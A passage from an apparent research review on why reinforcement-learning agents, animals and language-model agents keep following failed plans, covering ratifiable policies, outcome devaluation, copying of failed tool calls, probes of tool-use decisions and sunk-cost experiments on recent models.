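One possible reply is that an updateless agent can keep searching for better policies and always act on the best one it has found. If responding to new information has the highest expected value, the search should find a policy that does so. This would correct mistakes that came from thinking too little. But the agent still compares policies using its earlier probabilities, so if those are badly wrong, a longer search may only find a policy that fits the error better. Agents with different starting points may also settle on conflicting policies,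 unless they can agree on how to resolve their disputes.

### What reinforcement learning does to commitments

A system trained by reinforcement learning may learn its policy without reasoning about commitment. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies what such systems learn when their environment responds to their policy as well as to their actions. Its motivating example is a self-driving car. Careful driving prevents accidents on any given day, but if other drivers know the car is always careful, they may cut in front of it more often.

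They considered value-based agents, which estimate the reward for each action in each situation and learn to choose the action with the highest estimate. They proved that such an agent can settle only on a *ratifiable* policy, meaning one where no other action would earn more reward than the ones the agent takes, given that it follows the policy. The proof assumes that the agent eventually stops choosing actions it rates as inferior and that its estimates become accurate. It covers only situations the agent meets infinitely often.

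A ratifiable policy can be a bad one. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor puts money in a closed box only if it expects the agent not to take a second, open box. In the version Bell and colleagues used, always taking only the closed box earns 10, and always taking both earns 5. But whatever the agent's policy, taking both boxes on a particular occasion earns 5 more than taking only the closed box. Always taking both is therefore the only ratifiable policy, although it earns half as much as always taking only the closed box.

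The deterrence example has the same structure. Let r be the probability that the agent retaliates after an attack, and suppose that the chance of attack is 0.5 − 0.4r. The agent's expected loss in each encounter is

(0.5 − 0.4r)(100 + 50r) = 50 − 15r − 20r²

The agent's expected loss is smallest, at 15, if it always retaliates. But each time an attack comes, retaliating adds 50 to the loss and holding back adds nothing. The only ratifiable policy is never to retaliate (r = 0), which has an expected loss of 50, the worst of any available policy. A value-based agent that converges under the conditions of the theorem will have learned this policy.

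The agent would receive the same penalty of 50 for retaliating even if its threat had no effect on the chance of attack. It therefore can't tell from its estimates whether a useful threat happened to fail or the threat was never worth making, and training discourages retaliation in both cases.

A trained agent could still have such a commitment. If it stops exploring early, it may never accurately estimate what would happen if it held back. Bell and colleagues prove only a weaker result for such agents, and that result is compatible with always retaliating. Some agents also never settle on a policy. In a version of rock-paper-scissors where the penalty for losing is ten times the reward for winning, the agents in their experiments kept shifting between moves. Bell and colleagues didn't study policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly and are common in training language models.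 Those methods could also steer agents away from such commitments if they reward each action without accounting for how the policy affects an opponent's predictions.

Developers could avoid the problem by scoring whole policies instead of individual actions. If an agent tried always retaliating for a while and then never retaliating, against an opponent that noticed each change, it would find that it lost less by always retaliating. Developers could also program the response directly, creating something like Kavka's automatic retaliation machine.

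An agent's commitments can also prevent it from getting the experience it needs to evaluate them. Suppose an agent faces Parfit's hitchhiker problem repeatedly, with a large penalty instead of death in the desert, and decides to experiment by not paying the next time it reaches town. A driver who predicts perfectly foresees this and leaves the agent behind. Because the agent never reaches town, the experiment stays pending, and the driver leaves it behind again the next time. This is sometimes called stuck exploration. The agent could escape by scheduling its experiments for particular dates, so that each one expires whether or not it reaches town, but it would still never see what happens when it gets a lift and refuses to pay.

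Similarly, an agent that always makes threats can count how often attacks come despite the threat, but not how often they would come without it. If the true chance of an attack without a threat is 0.05 instead of 0.5, making no threat would have an expected loss of 5 instead of 15. The agent would have to stop making threats for a while to find this out.

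## How can a conclusion fail to change what a learned system does?

An agent can keep following a failed plan even if it never committed to the plan or invested anything in it. If it learned its behaviour from rewards or examples, a new conclusion may never reach whatever selects its actions, or may have too little effect on it. Psychologists found a simple way to test for this in rats.

### Outcome devaluation

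*Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (Adams and Dickinson, 1981) describes hungry rats that had learned to press a lever for sucrose pellets. The experimenters then paired the pellets with illness, so the rats no longer wanted them, and gave the rats the lever again. This procedure is called outcome devaluation. The lever delivers nothing during the final test, so a rat can't learn by pressing it that the outcome is now bad. If the rat presses less, it must be combining two things it learned separately, that the lever produces pellets and that the pellets make it ill.

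Drummond and Niv describe the two theories that this test separates. Edward Tolman thought animals learn which outcome an action leads to, in which case they should press less as soon as they stop wanting the outcome. Edward Thorndike thought reward only strengthens the link between a situation and a response, in which case a rat should keep pressing even then. According to *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, Adams discovered that moderately trained rats respond to devaluation, which fits Tolman's theory, while overtrained rats don't, which fits Thorndike's. An overtrained rat may therefore keep working for a pellet that it would refuse to eat.

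Overtraining doesn't always have this effect. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats that had pressed a lever for alcohol in at least 100 training sessions still pressed it less if they had drunk alcohol beforehand. With more training, some individuals became less sensitive to devaluation and others more sensitive. The evidence for sensitivity after a little training is more consistent, and *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* reports this sensitivity again in mice.

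The standard explanation comes from Daw, Niv and Dayan's 2005 paper, *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*. They proposed that the brain has two systems for choosing actions. One is model-based and works out the consequences of each action from a model of the world. The other is model-free and looks up a stored value for each action, learned from past reward. Looking up a value takes little computation, but stored values are slow to reflect new information. They suggested that the brain relies on whichever system's estimates are less uncertain at the time.

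Lesion experiments support the idea of two systems. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum learn to press normally but stay sensitive to devaluation no matter how long they train. Rats with damage to parts of the prefrontal cortex press out of habit even after brief training.

### A lever with an out-of-date value

Suppose pressing a lever has a stored value of 10, the outcome is now worth −5, and not pressing is worth 0. A model-based agent works out that pressing leads to the outcome worth −5, so it stops at once.

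A greedy model-free agent always takes the action with the higher stored value. After each press it moves that value part of the way towards the reward r it has just received:

new value = old value + 0.1 × (r − old value)

The 0.1 is its learning rate. With r = −5, the stored value after n more presses is

15 × 0.9ⁿ − 5.

This is 0.23 after ten presses and −0.29 after eleven, so the agent presses eleven more times. It would press two more times at a learning rate of 0.5, 110 more times at 0.01, and forever with learning switched off.

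The agent has to press the lever to learn that it shouldn't. Telling it that the outcome is now bad has no effect, because its method of choosing has no step that looks up what the outcome is worth. In the psychologists' version of the test, where pressing delivers nothing, r is 0 and the stored value shrinks towards 0 without ever falling below it. This agent would then press forever. (A real rat gets tired, which makes pressing worth slightly less than 0.)

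### When the estimate falls before the policy does

Some learning systems store a policy separately from a value, as the CoinRun agent did with its actor and critic. In actor-critic learning, the critic's errors train both parts, but the two parts can change at different speeds.

Suppose the actor presses the lever with probability 1/(1 + e^−θ), where θ is a number that training adjusts. Long training has brought θ to 5, so it presses 99.33% of the time. The critic's estimate, V, starts at 10. After each decision the system computes the critic's error, δ = r − V, and adds 0.1δ to V. A standard rule then changes θ after a press by

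0.1 × δ × (probability of not pressing).

The last factor is tiny, because the actor hardly ever does anything else. Here is what happens over an unbroken run of presses:

| Presses since the outcome changed | Critic's estimate | Actor's chance of pressing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 99.33% |
| 11 | −0.29 | 99.28% |
| 50 | −4.92 | 99.26% |

After fifty presses, the critic's estimate is almost exactly right, but the actor has barely changed. Because the critic now predicts the bad outcome, δ is close to zero and further presses teach the actor almost nothing. The actor learns mainly when it doesn't press, which happens about once in 135 decisions. The reward is then 0 instead of the predicted −5, but this raises the actor's chance of not pressing only from 0.7% to 1.2%.

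A higher learning rate for the actor or deliberate exploration would shorten the delay.

### Weights that no longer change

Developers usually leave a language model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) unchanged after release. Like the lever agent with learning switched off, the model then keeps any tendency that training stored in its weights, and a bad result can't weaken it.

Unlike the lever agent, a language model can switch to approach B after reading that A has failed. But while its weights are fixed, a new conclusion can affect its behavior only through its context. If the harness removes the conclusion from the context, the model goes back to behaving as before.

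In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) tested an agent running on a small Qwen2.5 model on 24 office tasks with simulated tools, such as a calendar and a contact list. When the harness kept each failed tool call and its error message in the context, as is usual, 31% of the agent's failed actions exactly repeated an action that had already failed. Earlier research had recommended deleting the failed attempt and letting the agent retry from a clean context. When Gumaan tried this, the repeat rate rose to 80%, and the share of runs that ended in a loop rose from 29% to 67%.

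The agent used greedy decoding, so it always wrote the most probable next token (a word or part of a word). Deleting the failed attempt restored the context that had produced it, so the agent wrote the same thing again. Random sampling would have added some variety, but it wouldn't have given the agent any information about which call to avoid.

So the context needs some record of the failure. But an ordinary record also contains the agent's past actions, which can make the model more likely to continue as before.

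### Treating past actions as evidence

A language model first learns by predicting text written by people, who often knew things they didn't put on the page. In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) explain how this can mislead a model once it starts to act. In their simplest example, one of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens that one. A model learns from records of the expert's choices and results, which leave out what the expert knew. It correctly learns that the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize.

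Now the model has to choose a box itself. It picks box 1 at random, then predicts that it will find the prize with certainty, because the expert always did. In the notation of causal inference, do(A = 1) means that the system set the action itself instead of observing someone else's choice. If Θ is the location of the prize, then

P(Θ = 1 | A = 1) = 1, but P(Θ = 1 | do(A = 1)) = 0.5.

The model uses the first probability when it should use the second. Ortega and colleagues call this an auto-suggestive delusion. The model treats its own guess as if it came from someone who knew the answer. They argue that a system should learn from the effects of its actions but not from the fact that it chose them.

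The same mistake could keep an agent working on a failed approach. Suppose approach A has an even chance of being workable. The engineers in the training data knew whether it was, and in any given hour they worked on A with probability 0.9 if it was workable and 0.3 if it wasn't. Each hour of work on A produces an error with probability 1 if A is unworkable and 0.5 if it is workable. The agent has worked on A for six hours and seen six errors.

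| What the model counts as evidence | Odds that A is workable | Probability | Chance of working on A in hour seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| The six errors | 1 to 64 | 1.5% | 31% |
| The six errors and its own six choices | 729 to 64 | 92% | 85% |

Each choice of A triples the model's odds that A is workable, because the engineers chose A three times as often when it was workable. Each error only halves those odds. The model accounts for the errors correctly, but its mistaken inference from its own choices outweighs them. An investor who has forgotten why they made an investment can sometimes treat it as evidence, because they knew of reasons for it at the time. This model's choices don't reflect any such knowledge.

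*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives an example closer to ordinary chatbot use. A model that can't identify a research paper's author guesses "Maxwell". It then takes its own answer as evidence that Maxwell is the author and repeats the mistake with more confidence.

Training a model on its own actions can reduce the problem, because the training data then shows how often its guesses fail. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* tested this with a simulated padlock that had 15 switches. The correct settings for the first ten were the same in every game, and those for the last five were random. A small model trained on experts who knew the whole code learned the first ten settings. It could only guess the last five, but it predicted that the lock would open once it had flipped them. After further training on its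 own games, a measure of this false prediction fell from 1.39 to 0.18. The model still lacked the full code, and its accuracy hardly changed, from 16% to 17%.

Turning a raw language model into an assistant usually involves training it on its own outputs, which should weaken auto-suggestive delusions. Douglas and colleagues did not measure this effect in full-scale language models.

### Expecting the next steps to go badly

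Douglas and colleagues also describe a mistake about the future, which they call predictor-policy incoherence. A model trained on many people's moves learns that someone's first move is evidence of their skill, and so of what they will do next. When the model itself is acting, it may judge a move by how well the people who made it did afterwards, even if the model would do better than they did.

In one example, a player chooses diamonds or hearts in each of three rounds. Choosing diamonds all three times always wins, but starting with a diamond and choosing a heart later always loses. Starting with a heart wins half the time, whatever follows. If the training data comes from players who chose at random, those who started with a diamond won only a quarter of the time, because they also had to pick diamonds in the next two rounds. So one third of the winning games began with a diamond and two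 thirds with a heart.

A common way to get good play from a predictive model is to tell it that the game ends in a win and let it predict the moves. This model would then start with a heart two times in three. A diamond is the best opening, because the model would always follow it with two more diamonds, the only way to win from there. The model usually starts with a heart anyway because the players in its data who started with a diamond usually didn't pick two more.

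Retraining the model on its own winning games corrects this. The model wins every game it begins with a diamond and half of the others, so each round of retraining doubles the odds that it starts with a diamond, from 1:2 to 1:1 to 2:1. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges on an optimal policy, provided the model starts with some chance of taking every action. They also trained a small model on every possible game of tic-tac-toe. Two rounds of retraining raised its average score when moving first from 0.71 to 0.83, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5.

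This kind of incoherence makes an agent too cautious rather than repetitive, but it could still discourage the agent from leaving a failed plan. Switching to another approach may require a dozen good steps in a row. If most people in the training data who tried that approach gave up or did it badly, the model may rate it poorly even if the model would carry out those steps well.

An agent's past mistakes could affect it through a similar inference. A transcript full of clumsy steps is evidence that a clumsy agent is producing it, so an accurate predictor would continue with more clumsy steps. Experiments are needed to determine whether a history of dead ends affects frontier models this way.

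### Copying the call that failed

An agent may also repeat a failed action simply because the text of that action is in its context. Gumaan measured this in six models trained to follow instructions, from four model families. For each test item, Gumaan wrote a tool call that would fail and compared the model's probability of producing that call before and after the harness recorded the failure. The measure is

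G = log π(a | C) − log π(a | C, a, e),

where C is the context before the attempt, a is the failed call and e is its error message. If the record discourages a repeat, G is positive.

G was negative for all six models. On average, recording the failure raised the odds of each token of the failed call by a factor of 2.8. Gumaan also compared the failed call with one correct and two wrong alternatives. The failed call's share of the total probability of all four rose from 0.06 to 0.54. Under greedy decoding, the models reproduced the failed call exactly on none of the items before reading about the failure and on 19% afterwards.

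To test whether the models were just misunderstanding the error messages, Gumaan replaced the error with a neutral message that acknowledged the call without indicating whether it had worked. The models still became much more likely to repeat the failed call. Gumaan attributes 83% of the harm to the presence of the call's exact text and the rest to the message that it failed.

In a second test, three of the models had to repair short Python programs. Real error output from Python made them slightly less likely to repeat the faulty program, but the effect of having the program in the context was typically about 61 times as large.

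Neither a longer error message with a hint about the correct call nor an instruction not to repeat failed calls had a measurable effect on the chance of a repeat. A second failure of the same call made another repeat more likely. Replacing the failed call in the record with a short description of what had gone wrong removed 76% of the harm.

Repeating less did not make the agent more successful on the office tasks. When Gumaan blocked it from writing any string that had already failed, exact repeats fell from 31% to 8%, but it still completed 42% of the tasks. The instruction not to repeat calls raised success to 58%, with no statistically clear change in repetition. (One passage of the paper reports that the instruction increased repetition, but its own results give 24% with the instruction and 31% without.)

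The largest model had 1.7 billion parameters, very small by current standards. Within each family, the larger model was less affected. Extending a straight line through the six results suggests the harm would disappear at about 38 billion parameters, but leaving out one model at a time gives estimates from 20 to 79 billion. Gumaan rejects the extrapolation and leaves the question open for frontier models.

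The experiment also doesn't fully separate copying from auto-suggestive delusion. A model that treated its own past call as evidence that the call was right would also become more likely to repeat it after a neutral message. Gumaan's explanation, that language models generally tend to continue patterns in their context, is plausible, but the 83% could include both effects.

### Reading the conclusion and the decision separately

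If researchers could read both a conclusion inside a network and the decision that follows, they might see where the two stop matching. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) tried this for the decision to use a tool in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*. They gave four models 4,000 arithmetic problems with a calculator available, and 817 factual questions with a search tool.

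The researchers first had each model answer every question ten times without the tool. If any of the ten answers was wrong, they counted the tool as necessary for that model on that question. They then made the tool available and recorded whether the model used it. The model's choice didn't match its need in 26.5% to 54.0% of cases on arithmetic and 30.8% to 41.8% on factual questions.

Their counts for arithmetic also show how often each model used the calculator when it needed it and when it didn't:

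| Model | Used it when needed | Used it when not needed | Mismatch | Mismatch if it had never used it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 76% | 45% | 41.7% | 14.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 30% | 15% | 26.5% | 20.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26% | 14% | 38.5% | 40.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 25% | 31% | 54.0% | 52.1% |

Llama-3.2-3B used the calculator less often when it needed it than when it didn't. Three of the four models would have had fewer mismatches between need and use if they had never used the calculator. But this measure treats an unnecessary call as being as bad as a missed one. Most of Qwen3-8B's mismatches were unnecessary calls, and checking a sum on a calculator is often sensible caution.

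Cheng and colleagues then trained two probes on each model's internal activity, one to predict whether the model needed the tool and the other whether it would call the tool. Both probes worked reasonably well on arithmetic, but the need for the tool was harder to predict on factual questions.

Each probe corresponds to a direction in the space of the network's internal activity, and the researchers measured the angle between the two directions. In some middle layers the directions partly aligned. In the late layers, at the last token before the model began its reply, they were close to perpendicular, as they were in a much larger model, Llama-3.1-70B. The researchers also traced individual cases and found that the "need" probe was usually right when the model's action was wrong. They concluded that most of the mismatch arises between recognising the need and acting on it.

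Pushing the network's activity along the "call" probe's direction corrected between 66% and 100% of the mistaken decisions, depending on the model and task, which is good evidence that the network uses what this probe reads. Cheng and colleagues didn't run the same test on the "need" probe, and they describe its result as only correlational. What the "need" probe reads therefore hasn't been shown to meet Herrmann and Levinstein's condition that a belief-like representation must help produce the model's output.

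The probe may instead have detected something that only correlates with need. Long sums are harder than short ones, so a probe that detected length would predict quite well whether the model needed a calculator. The network could then encode that the sum is long without encoding that the network is likely to get it wrong.

The angle between the directions is also weak evidence of a broken connection. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two directions chosen at random are nearly perpendicular. Probes trained to predict calls and needs should differ anyway, since the models' calls matched their needs so poorly. A network could also use information about need in its middle layers and no longer carry it in the same form by the last layer.

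Cheng and colleagues did show that the "need" probe can be useful. On questions held out of the probe's training, they forced each model to call the tool whenever the probe predicted a need and to answer directly otherwise. For Llama-3.1-8B on arithmetic, the mismatch fell from 37.8% to 14.8%. For Qwen3-8B it fell from 41.6% to 9.4%, though much of that improvement came from making fewer calls, since never using the calculator would have reduced the mismatch to about 14.5%. So the network contains information that could improve the decision, whether or not it normally uses that information.

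In a further test, the researchers first asked each model to say "yes" or "no" to whether it needed a tool, then told it to answer the question. With its verdict in the context, Qwen3-8B contradicted it on only 2% of the arithmetic problems. But its verdicts were poor predictors of when it needed the calculator, scoring 0.20 on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Llama-3.1-8B said "no" to all 817 factual questions and then never used the search tool, although it had needed the tool for more than a quarter of them.

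## Do language models show the sunk cost effect?

Language models learn from text written by people, so they could easily pick up the human habit of honouring sunk costs. Researchers have mostly tested for this by adapting psychology experiments designed for people. When the test is a short story about a failing project, models usually abandon the project. They abandon failing work less reliably when they are partway through a task and their context includes a record of their earlier steps.

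### Deciding on paper

In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) gave versions of Staw's investment exercise to one model, OpenAI's o4-mini, in four studies totaling 6,500 trials. In the first study, the model played a financial executive at a company with two divisions. One division had received $10 million of research money, and five years later the model had to divide another $20 million between the two. The model had made the first investment itself in half of the trials, and a predecessor had made it in the other half.

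| Who made the first investment | Given to that division after it did badly | Given to that division after it did well |
|---|---|---|
| The model | $4.65 million | $14.41 million |
| A predecessor | $5.18 million | $14.19 million |

The model gave a failing division about a quarter of the money, and slightly less if it had chosen that division itself. Staw's students did the opposite, investing most after their own bad decisions. (The model that chose for itself also read that management was watching and that its job depended on sound judgement, which may explain the small difference.)

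In the second study, the model advised a vice-president who had made the first investment alone. In 500 trials, it never supported a plan to put more money into a division that had done badly. But according to the published figures, it supported a plan to move money out of a failing division in only 63 of 500 trials, so its refusals may show only that it objected to whatever the vice-president proposed after a bad result.

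Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, found no sunk cost effect in another OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120B. The model read a story about a project and decided whether to continue it. Only some versions of the story mentioned money already invested, and the effect is how much more often the model chose to continue when the story mentioned the money. Bose puts the effect at about 35 percentage points in people.

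Bose also varied whether the prompt named the experiment, whether the story was the textbook one or an invented one, and whether the model was given an agreeable personality, a sceptical one or none. This gave twelve combinations, with 160 responses in each. The effect was exactly zero in nine of them. In the other three, it was at most 1.9 points in either direction.

Naming an experiment can greatly change this model's behaviour. In Bose's version of Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, several scripted participants give the same obviously wrong answer before the model answers. With no personality assigned, gpt-oss-120B never followed them on the textbook task when the prompt presented it as routine, but followed them 83.3% of the time when the prompt named the experiment. The model didn't reproduce the sunk cost effect on cue in the same way, perhaps because most writing about sunk costs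 tells the reader to ignore them.

In Bose's stories, the model read that continuing had poor prospects and that abandoning the project was more cost-effective, so it only had to accept what it read. Most of Arkes and Blumer's students chose to finish their plane despite similarly bad news. The result is therefore good evidence that this model has nothing like the human effect in stories of this kind. But a story in which abandoning is plainly right would not reveal a weaker effect. A weaker effect would matter only in close decisions, such as when an agent estimates approach A's chance of success at just under the 12% break-even point.

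### Peers and personas

Barkett and colleagues found much more escalation in their other two studies. In the third study, two agents exchanged three rounds of messages about what to do after a failed investment. They escalated in 46.2% of trials when one was the vice-president and the other only an adviser, and in 99.2% (249 of 251) when they were equals.

These numbers are hard to interpret. The paper gives the average share of money for one of the divisions as 0.462 in the unequal pairs, 0.992 in the equal pairs and 0.487 overall, but the two groups were almost the same size, so the overall average should be about 0.73. Every trial also followed a failure, so we can't compare these pairs with pairs whose first investment had gone well. Equal partners may tend to agree on backing one division heavily whether or not their first investment failed.

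In the fourth study, a single model played a vice-president of finance who had championed a division for over twenty years while it declined. The character was going through a divorce, had a child's college fees to pay, and held stock options whose value depended on the failing division. On average, the model gave that division 68.95% of a $50 million budget, and it gave at least 60% in 97.45% of trials.

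The stock options make this a poor test of sunk costs, because they give the character a reason to care about the division's future. Giving the division more money might fail by the company's standard and still serve the character's own goal. Barkett and colleagues did not test a version without the personal pressures, and they compared the result only with an even split. The 2,000 trials are also less independent than they look, since the published quartiles imply that at least a quarter of the answers were exactly 64.61% and about another quarter were exactly 83.60%. The study shows that a prompt can lead this model to back a losing project, but it doesn't show which part of the prompt was responsible.

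### Choosing the same goal again

*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) tested five models from 2025 in a fishing game that psychologists designed to study persistence in people. In each of 300 rounds, the game offers different amounts of crab, octopus and fish, and the player picks one kind for the net. The player scores a point when the net reaches 33. A net can hold only one kind of animal, so switching kinds empties it. The offers drift over time and sometimes jump.

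The contents of the net are not a sunk cost, because they bring the next point closer. Suppose the net already has 20 crabs in it, and each round offers 2 crabs or 6 octopuses. If the offers stay the same, filling the net with crabs takes seven more rounds, while starting again with octopuses takes six, so the player should throw the crabs away. With 25 crabs in the net, filling it takes only four more rounds, so the player should keep collecting crabs.

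The researchers calculated how much better switching had to be before a player was as likely to switch as to stay. An ideal player scores 0, and a positive score means the player stays too long.

| Player | Persistence score | Nets filled |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3.17 | 38.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.49 | 39.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.67 | 34.1 |
| GPT-5 | 4.55 | 36.7 |
| Centaur (trained on psychology experiments) | −1.68 | 20.1 |

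Gemini and Qwen persisted about as much as people did, and GPT-5 persisted more. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has no score because it hardly ever switched animals, doing so only once in each of 10 games and never in the other 30. The game listed the offers in random order, so Claude wasn't just picking whatever came first.

This shows excessive persistence, but not that past investment caused it. Showing the cause would have required varying how much a player had already put in while keeping the amount still needed the same. The prompt also listed every earlier choice, so a model that tended to repeat its last answer would also score highly.

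The study's main experiment suggests that some models repeat a choice even when there is no penalty for changing it. Players chose which of six potions to brew and then guessed the recipe. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the same potion as on the previous trial 93% of the time, although only 7% of its recipes worked. It could have found any two-ingredient recipe in at most twelve attempts by trying the possible orders in turn. GPT-5 also repeated its choice 93% of the time, but 87% of its recipes worked, so it was mostly repeating a choice that worked. Claude's failure depended partly on the setting, since its success rate rose to 45% when the researchers replaced the potions with acrobatic moves.

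### Ten searches down the wrong path

A long history might make an agent less flexible, whatever the history contains. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, designed an experiment to separate this effect from the effect of failed work. They wrote 200 small fictional worlds, each with about two dozen short documents, and gave agents a search tool and a question. One question was which organisation the curator of the "Norwick Trials" founded. The route to the answer runs through four documents, about the event, a delegation, the delegation's leader and the organisation she founded. Another trail starts from the organising committee and does not lead to the answer.

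Before the agent began, the researchers added ten searches along the wrong trail, with their results, to its history as if the agent had made them. They then told it to continue where it had left off. They compared this history with an empty one and with a neutral one of almost the same length, whose ten searches covered unrelated documents from the same world. They counted an agent as switching if at least one of its new searches returned mostly documents from the productive route.

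Let p₀, p_N and p_D be the rates of switching with the empty, neutral and dead-end histories. The total loss of switching then splits into two parts:

p₀ − p_D = (p₀ − p_N) + (p_N − p_D)

The first part is the effect of having any history, and the second is the effect of the dead-end content. The table gives both in percentage points.

| Model | General load | Dead-end content | 95% interval for dead-end content | Dead-end effect detected? |
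|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 6.7 | 3.3 to 11.1 | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 7.5 | 4.0 to 12.0 | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 | 8.0 | 4.4 to 12.6 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 15.0 | 10.3 to 20.6 | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0 | 3.6 | 0.9 to 7.2 | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 5.0 | 2.1 to 9.0 | Yes |
| Qwen3-Next | 13.0 (detected) | 63.5 | 55.3 to 70.1 | Yes |
| GLM-5 | 0 | 17.4 | 12.4 to 23.4 | Yes |
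| MiniMax M2.5 | 0 | 0 | −1.9 to 1.9 | No |

With an empty history, every model switched in every world. The neutral history reduced switching only for Qwen3-Next, to 87%, and the dead-end history reduced Qwen3-Next's switching to 23.5%. Qwen3-Next switched much less often after only two dead-end searches, while the other models changed less or not at all as the history grew.

Most models show a modest sunk cost effect. Opus 5 still switched in 85% of worlds, and GPT-5.6 Luna failed to switch in only 7 of 197. But the effect doesn't seem to shrink as models improve. Among the four Claude models, the strongest, Opus 5, showed the largest effect.

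Some of the effect may come from the experiment's design. An agent told to continue from where it left off has a route to continue in the dead-end history but not in the neutral one, so an agent that stays on the dead-end route may just be following that instruction. The measure also counts only searches, so it could miss an agent's first step onto the productive route. In the published example, the first page of dead-end results already lists a document from that route. An agent could open it without searching for it, though it would probably need to search again later.

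The dead-end history also includes no statement that the trail has failed, so an agent that stays on it may never have concluded that it should leave. The experiment shows that a record of unproductive work can keep an agent on the same path, but not that the agent stays there against its own judgement.

### Does it matter whose work it was?

Staw thought people persist with a failing course of action to justify their own earlier choices. If models did the same, they would abandon a failing approach more readily when someone else had pursued it. Xiao and Yu tested this by giving agents a written summary of the same ten searches, described either as the agent's own work so far or as notes from a previous assistant.

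None of the ten models switched detectably more or less often when the earlier work was someone else's rather than its own. For eight of them, the results ruled out a difference of more than five points either way. The largest estimate was for Qwen3-Next, which switched 8 points less often when the work was someone else's, but this narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance even before correction for multiple tests. Self-justification would also predict the opposite, with the model switching less often when the work was its own. The estimate would make more sense if the model treated the notes as evidence, since an assistant who ran ten searches on the committee presumably had some reason to.

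Barkett and colleagues' first study also counts against self-justification, because o4-mini gave less money to a failing division it had chosen itself. But *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) reports that a model tended to stick with an earlier answer it could see, provided the answer was its own. When told that the answer came from another model, it changed its mind 33.2% of the time, about the same as when it saw no earlier answer (31.3%).

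The two results can both be right. An earlier answer is a claim that a model can defend, whereas ten searches don't commit the agent to any answer. Xiao and Yu also tested ownership with a summary, but in their main experiment it was a history of tool calls that made agents switch less. If a summary makes an agent persist less than a history does, there may have been little persistence for ownership to increase. So the evidence is against self-justification as the explanation for this persistence, but nobody has tested ownership with the kind of history that produced it.

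### What a prefilled history cannot show

Escalation of commitment starts with a decision, but in the main experiment the researchers made that decision for the agents by prefilling their history with ten searches along the wrong trail. A real agent might have given up after three searches, but these agents had no chance to stop earlier. In the published example, the history also leaves out any reasoning a real agent might have written between searches. And the ten searches didn't use up any of the agent's twelve allowed tool calls, so it had no sunk cost.

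A model may also react differently to text it didn't write. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports that language models trained further after the initial text-prediction stage recognise and react to their own output. Xiao and Yu couldn't run the main experiment on Claude Fable 5 because its safety layer blocks fabricated tool histories.

They also tried a version without any prefilled work. The agents did their own searching, but the researchers rigged the first five pages of results to lead towards the dead end. From the sixth search on, the tool worked normally.

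| Model | Switched after a prefilled dead end | Runs that reached a normal search | Switched in those runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 93% | 76 of 196 | 49% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85% | 199 of 200 | 85% |
| Qwen3-Next | 24% | 25 of 200 | 96% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 100% | 166 of 200 | 99% |

Opus 5 and MiniMax behaved much as before, but Haiku 4.5 became far less likely to switch and Qwen3-Next far more likely. Most of Qwen3-Next's runs ended before it made a sixth search, so the 25 that remain may be unusual. This version also has no neutral comparison, and the agents had fewer tool calls left after the dead end. Xiao and Yu treat it as exploratory, but it gives a reason not to assume that a model's response to a prefilled dead end predicts its response to one it reached on its own.

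### Why the studies disagree

In the stories, the prompt gives the model the past investment, clear evidence that the project is failing, and a question about what to do. The model only has to apply a principle taught in any economics textbook. The fishing game and the search worlds include no mention of sunk costs and no question about giving up. The model has to work out without prompting that its current path may be a poor one, while much of the text in front of it records steps along that path.

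A model could therefore know that sunk costs are irrelevant and still stay on a dead-end trail because nothing has made it reconsider, like the bold agents in the Tileworld that kept walking towards a hole that had disappeared. The tendency to copy from context, which Gumaan measured in small models, could also keep it there, as could mistakenly treating its own past actions as evidence. None of these explanations involves a wish to recover what is lost, so "sunk cost effect" may be the wrong name for what happened in the search worlds. They also imply that a developer can't find out whether an agent will abandon approach A at hour six by asking it what it thinks of sunk costs.

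No model was tested in more than one of the four studies, which weakens this explanation because differences between the models might account for the results. Perhaps o4-mini and gpt-oss-120B would have left the search trail as readily as MiniMax M2.5 did, and perhaps Qwen3-Next would have kept funding the failing division. Models within the search experiment differed enough to make this possible. A better test would present the same dead end to one model in two forms, as a story followed by a question about whether to continue and as a history of its own tool calls without that question.

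## Do language-model agents act on the conclusions they state?

An agent that keeps following a failed policy may never have concluded that it should stop. To test whether agents act on their conclusions, researchers have an agent write down what it thinks before it acts, then compare what it wrote with what it did.

An agent's actions can differ from its stated conclusions for more than one reason. Suppose an agent that manages a warehouse reads that ships are waiting sixteen days for a berth. It has to infer that the port is congested (the diagnosis), conclude that it should fly some stock in (the decision), and place the order (the act). If it diagnoses the congestion and still runs out of stock, it may have made a bad decision and carried it out perfectly, or it may have decided to fly stock in and then not placed the order. The second failure is much closer to weakness of will. Studies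 of the knowing-doing gap often compare the diagnosis with the act and leave out the decision.

### The right calculation and the wrong button

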